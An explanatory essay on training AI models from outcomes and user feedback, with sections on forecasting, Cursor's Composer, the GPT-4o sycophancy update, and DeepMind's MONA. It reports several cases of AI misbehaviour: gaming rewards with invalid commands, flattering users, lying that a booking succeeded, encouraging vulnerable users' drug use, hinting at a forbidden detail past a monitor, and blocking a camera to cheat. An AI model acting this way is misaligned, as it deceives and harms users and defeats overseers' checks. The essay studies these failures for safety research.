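The researchers tested the model on 293 later questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Training reduced its average squared error, known as the Brier score, from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model did barely better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. A model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without the training. The researchers work for the company that developed the method, but anyone can check how the events turned out. The second model did not receive the forecasts, so the first could not earn reward by making them persuasive.

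Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper from the same company, describes how a common training algorithm can make a model overconfident. The algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast does better on average. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences equally large. Since the 100% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, the model learns to say 100%.

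With this algorithm, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalties for such text made it less common but didn't eliminate it. The best version scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the prices on Polymarket, a betting site. Bettors there have money at stake, but the prices also pool many opinions, so the comparison doesn't show that stakes made anyone more accurate.

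Later systems also learned to gather their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web before answering. It outperformed four larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and training cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains models on new questions as the answers arrive. Three open models trained this way improved over successive days.

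Forecasts are easier to grade by outcomes than advice is. A forecast normally doesn't change the event, so developers can use one result to grade every forecast the model might have made. Advice changes what people do, so developers can use a result to grade only the reply that led to it.

### Code that users keep

Cursor, a code editor, suggests what a programmer might type next, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The company trains this feature on users' responses, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

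$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Accepting a suggestion is still an immediate judgement. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built on an open-source editor. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. That is enough time for users to recognise a line they were about to type, but not to find a subtle bug in it.

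Cursor uses somewhat later signs to train Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company retrains it on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison, a new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

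Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who want their work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for code that fails as soon as someone runs it. But the company noticed the second trick by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and might have missed a trick that didn't change that frequency. A user's code can also contain a security flaw for months and still count as a success.

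### The GPT-4o update

Most chatbot users can't test an answer as quickly as a programmer can run code. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's explanation.

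OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving memory and newer data. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

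OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. In this case, the paid testers were better judges than people with real questions. But they didn't identify the sycophancy either, since some were more concerned about tone and style.

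In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Collecting feedback over a longer period would not necessarily have helped. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI treated daily and weekly return visits as key measures of success, and that the version it released had brought users back more often in tests.

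The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. That count can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or how many involved the April update. But people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and measuring success by visits counts both.

Return visits can also fail to reflect harms that users don't notice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became somewhat less lonely and spent more time with other people. They had mostly used AI for productivity, and some now asked a person for help instead. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced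 their answers. Even so, a company that rewarded a chatbot for daily visits could not detect this harm from the visits alone.

### Users who are easiest to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns if some users reward bad behaviour. They trained small models over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds, although the developer had trained the original model to be safe.

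The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users open to such encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged only the vulnerable users, even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. A developer who looked at average ratings or read a few dozen conversations would probably have missed this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

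Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

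Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder than users for a chatbot to target individually. The chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, including weaknesses that a chatbot trained on their feedback could learn to exploit.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers told the models what to reward, so the experiments show what training does if such users exist but not how common they are. The researchers didn't repeat the experiments with real people, partly because it might have been unethical, but a company that trains on its customers' ratings is running a similar experiment.

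### What people click on and what they want

Social media companies have been learning from users' behaviour for much longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by how likely each user was to reply, share or linger. The researchers collected each user's top ten posts in this ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post.

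Users wanted to see Twitter's chosen posts slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see its chosen political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's chosen posts also expressed more anger and more hostility to the other political side, and left users with a worse opinion of that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site.

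For political posts, users' behavior was a worse guide to what they wanted than their answers were. This result assumes that the answers reflect what users want, but people may say they want worthier posts than they really enjoy. And although a click is a real action, it has hardly any consequences for the person clicking, so the study can't show how people judge when they have a lot to lose.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by users' answers. This reduced anger and hostility, mostly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so a feed based on what users say they want may suit them well without helping the people they dislike.

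### How many outcomes it takes

Even a well-chosen outcome depends partly on luck, so a developer needs many cases to learn from it. Suppose one kind of reply leads to success with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

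cases in each group. For success rates of 52% and 50%, that is about 9,800. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Ratings can require much less data than outcomes when raters know what to look for. If raters pick the better reply 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, about 200 comparisons are enough to show which reply is better. But raters may share a bias, so a developer has to choose between ratings that may mislead and outcomes that are noisy. Cursor's Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day, which is enough to average out the noise. A chatbot that advises people on a rare disease has too few users to do the same.

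Outcomes can also mislead when the people who get one reply differ from those who get another. In a made-up example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 100 of them are seriously ill. A cautious reply lowers the risk of harm from 20% to 15% for the seriously ill and from 2% to 1% for everyone else. The chatbot gives this reply to 80 of the seriously ill and 90 of the others. About 7.6% of the people who get the cautious reply come to harm, compared with 2.4% of the rest. A developer who trained on these figures would discourage the cautious reply, even though it lowers the risk for both groups.

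Choosing replies at random removes this bias, because the two groups are then equally ill on average. But it doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, but regret over a television may take a month to appear, and regret over a career change may take several years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model that gave the advice.

### Predicting late outcomes from early signs

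Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training, whose effect on earnings may take a decade to emerge. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed a solution in *The Surrogate Index*. Let *S* be a set of early signs, such as employment in the first year, and *Y* the late outcome. From older data, researchers estimate the average late outcome for each pattern of early signs, *h*(*S*) = 𝔼[*Y* | *S*]. They then compare this prediction between people who received the programme (*W* = 1) and people who didn't (*W* = 0):

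$$\text{estimated effect} = \mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[h(S)\mid W=0]$$

The method could have used the first year and a half of data from a job training programme in California to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The key assumption is that the programme affects the late outcome, *Y*, only through the early signs. Among people with the same early signs, knowing who received the programme must not help to predict *Y*. The link between early signs and late outcomes must also be the same in the older data.

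Training a chatbot can easily break the first condition. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 80% of users who return within a week are glad of the advice a year later, compared with 40% of those who don't. If half of all users return, 60% of all users will be glad. If a new version raises the return rate to 60%, the index predicts that 64% will be glad. But if the extra users returned because the new version flattered them, and they are no more likely to be glad of the advice a year later, the true figure is still 60%.

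Unlike a job training programme, a chatbot rewarded by the index adjusts to improve the early signs, and it may learn to raise them without changing the outcome. The developer would have to keep checking the index against late outcomes from recent versions, which brings back some of the waiting.

### Good decisions with bad results

People who see a result also tend to judge the decision by it, even when luck determined the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described decisions to students, along with everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a doctor chose an operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life if it succeeded, but that kills 8% of patients. Students thought better of the decision if the patient survived than if he died. The students who were asked whether the result should count agreed that it shouldn't.

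Over thousands of cases this bias may do little damage, because a reply that usually turns out well will collect mostly good ratings. The danger is greater when bad results are rare and cases are few. If an operation has a death rate of 8%, there is a 43% chance that all of the first ten patients survive. Raters would probably overrate the advice to operate after seeing no deaths in ten operations, and underrate it after seeing two. A rater who knows only the death rate can judge the advice without being swayed by luck, provided that rate is right.

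### Approving a step before seeing the result

Outcome training also poses a safety problem, because an AI can earn a high reward through a plan that nobody would endorse. AI researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a sales agent might help a shopper list the features they want in a television, then earn reward if the purchase matches the list. The agent could learn to suggest only features that the shop's televisions have. Each step looks harmless, but together they mean the reward no longer measures whether the shopper got what they wanted.

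Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this without having to detect it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose an action *a* in situation *s* to maximise different quantities:

$$\text{Ordinary: } r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s_t,a_t) + A(s_t,a_t)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted by γ. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward *r* and for *A*, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what the step led to. The sales agent would then gain nothing from a narrow list unless the overseer thought it was a good idea.

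Researchers at Google DeepMind compared ordinary training with MONA in three small settings where they knew how the model could cheat. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

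In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. A monitor penalised any mention of a personal detail that the model was supposed to ignore. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the detail through the summary's tone, which the monitor didn't detect. The model trained with MONA decided without using the detail.

The third was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. In results the DeepMind team released, ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that under MONA the agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

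In the two settings with language models, both methods received the same feedback, so the difference came from how much later a reward could come and still count toward a step. A further experiment based approval on outcomes. A fixed copy of a model finished each loan decision, and the researchers rewarded the summary according to the result. The model being trained began hinting at the forbidden detail again.

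That result is a reason for caution about hindsight simulation, which also rewards a reply for its consequences. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that Liang and colleagues' method addresses a problem that their own, MONA, can't. The false television reply does its damage in a single step, and an overseer who believes it will approve it, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive to give it. Hindsight could expose that reply, but it might reward the sales agent's narrow list, which MONA gives the agent no incentive to produce.

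Systems trained with MONA also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo beat a Go champion in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rejected that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to find and fix reward hacking. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer understand.

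Under MONA, a model could still learn to take steps that impress the overseer and achieve nothing, because it has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step. The defence of MONA is that people can judge one step more reliably than the result of weeks of work, since the model may have tampered with the evidence in earlier steps. Training on short horizons avoids encouraging longer-term aims, but a model may have picked them up elsewhere.

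It is unclear whether a realistic overseer would be good enough. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with approval from a program trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. Because it rarely completed the task, it also had little opportunity to cheat.

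### Who pays for the lesson

When a company learns from outcomes, the people who got the worse answer suffer the consequences. In a test with 9,800 people per group and success rates of 52% and 50%, about 196 more people fail in the worse group. The company can't know beforehand which answer is worse, and without the test, everyone may keep getting that one. It could refund those 196 people if the answers were about televisions, but it couldn't undo the harm if they were about chest pain.

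Medical researchers deal with the same problem by randomising patients only when experts don't know which treatment is better. They ask for consent and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. An AI company could adopt these rules for advice about health or money, and use outcome training more freely for code suggestions, where a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of the user's attention.

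Consent is harder to get right in a chat than in a clinic. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in test phase in some cases. Volunteers know they are trying something new, but they may be more enthusiastic and less vulnerable than other users, and so miss the most important problems. The 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment would not have known they were in that group. Someone in a crisis also cannot easily weigh the risks of an experiment.

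A user's informed consent doesn't cover other people affected by a chatbot's reply. If a letter the chatbot wrote for a landlord frightens a tenant into leaving, the outcome counts as a success. A user whom the chatbot flattered after a quarrel may still be content a month later, while the partner who never got an apology has no way to rate the reply. In such cases, training on outcome-linked feedback could make a chatbot worse than training on ordinary raters' preferences would.

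A company could also try to record what happens to these other people. But it would have to follow tenants and partners who never used its product or agreed to take part, and the landlord could hardly consent for them. It would be more practical to have an outside rater check replies for harm before any outcome counts as a reward, although a model may learn to cause subtler harm that the rater misses, as happened in the booking task.
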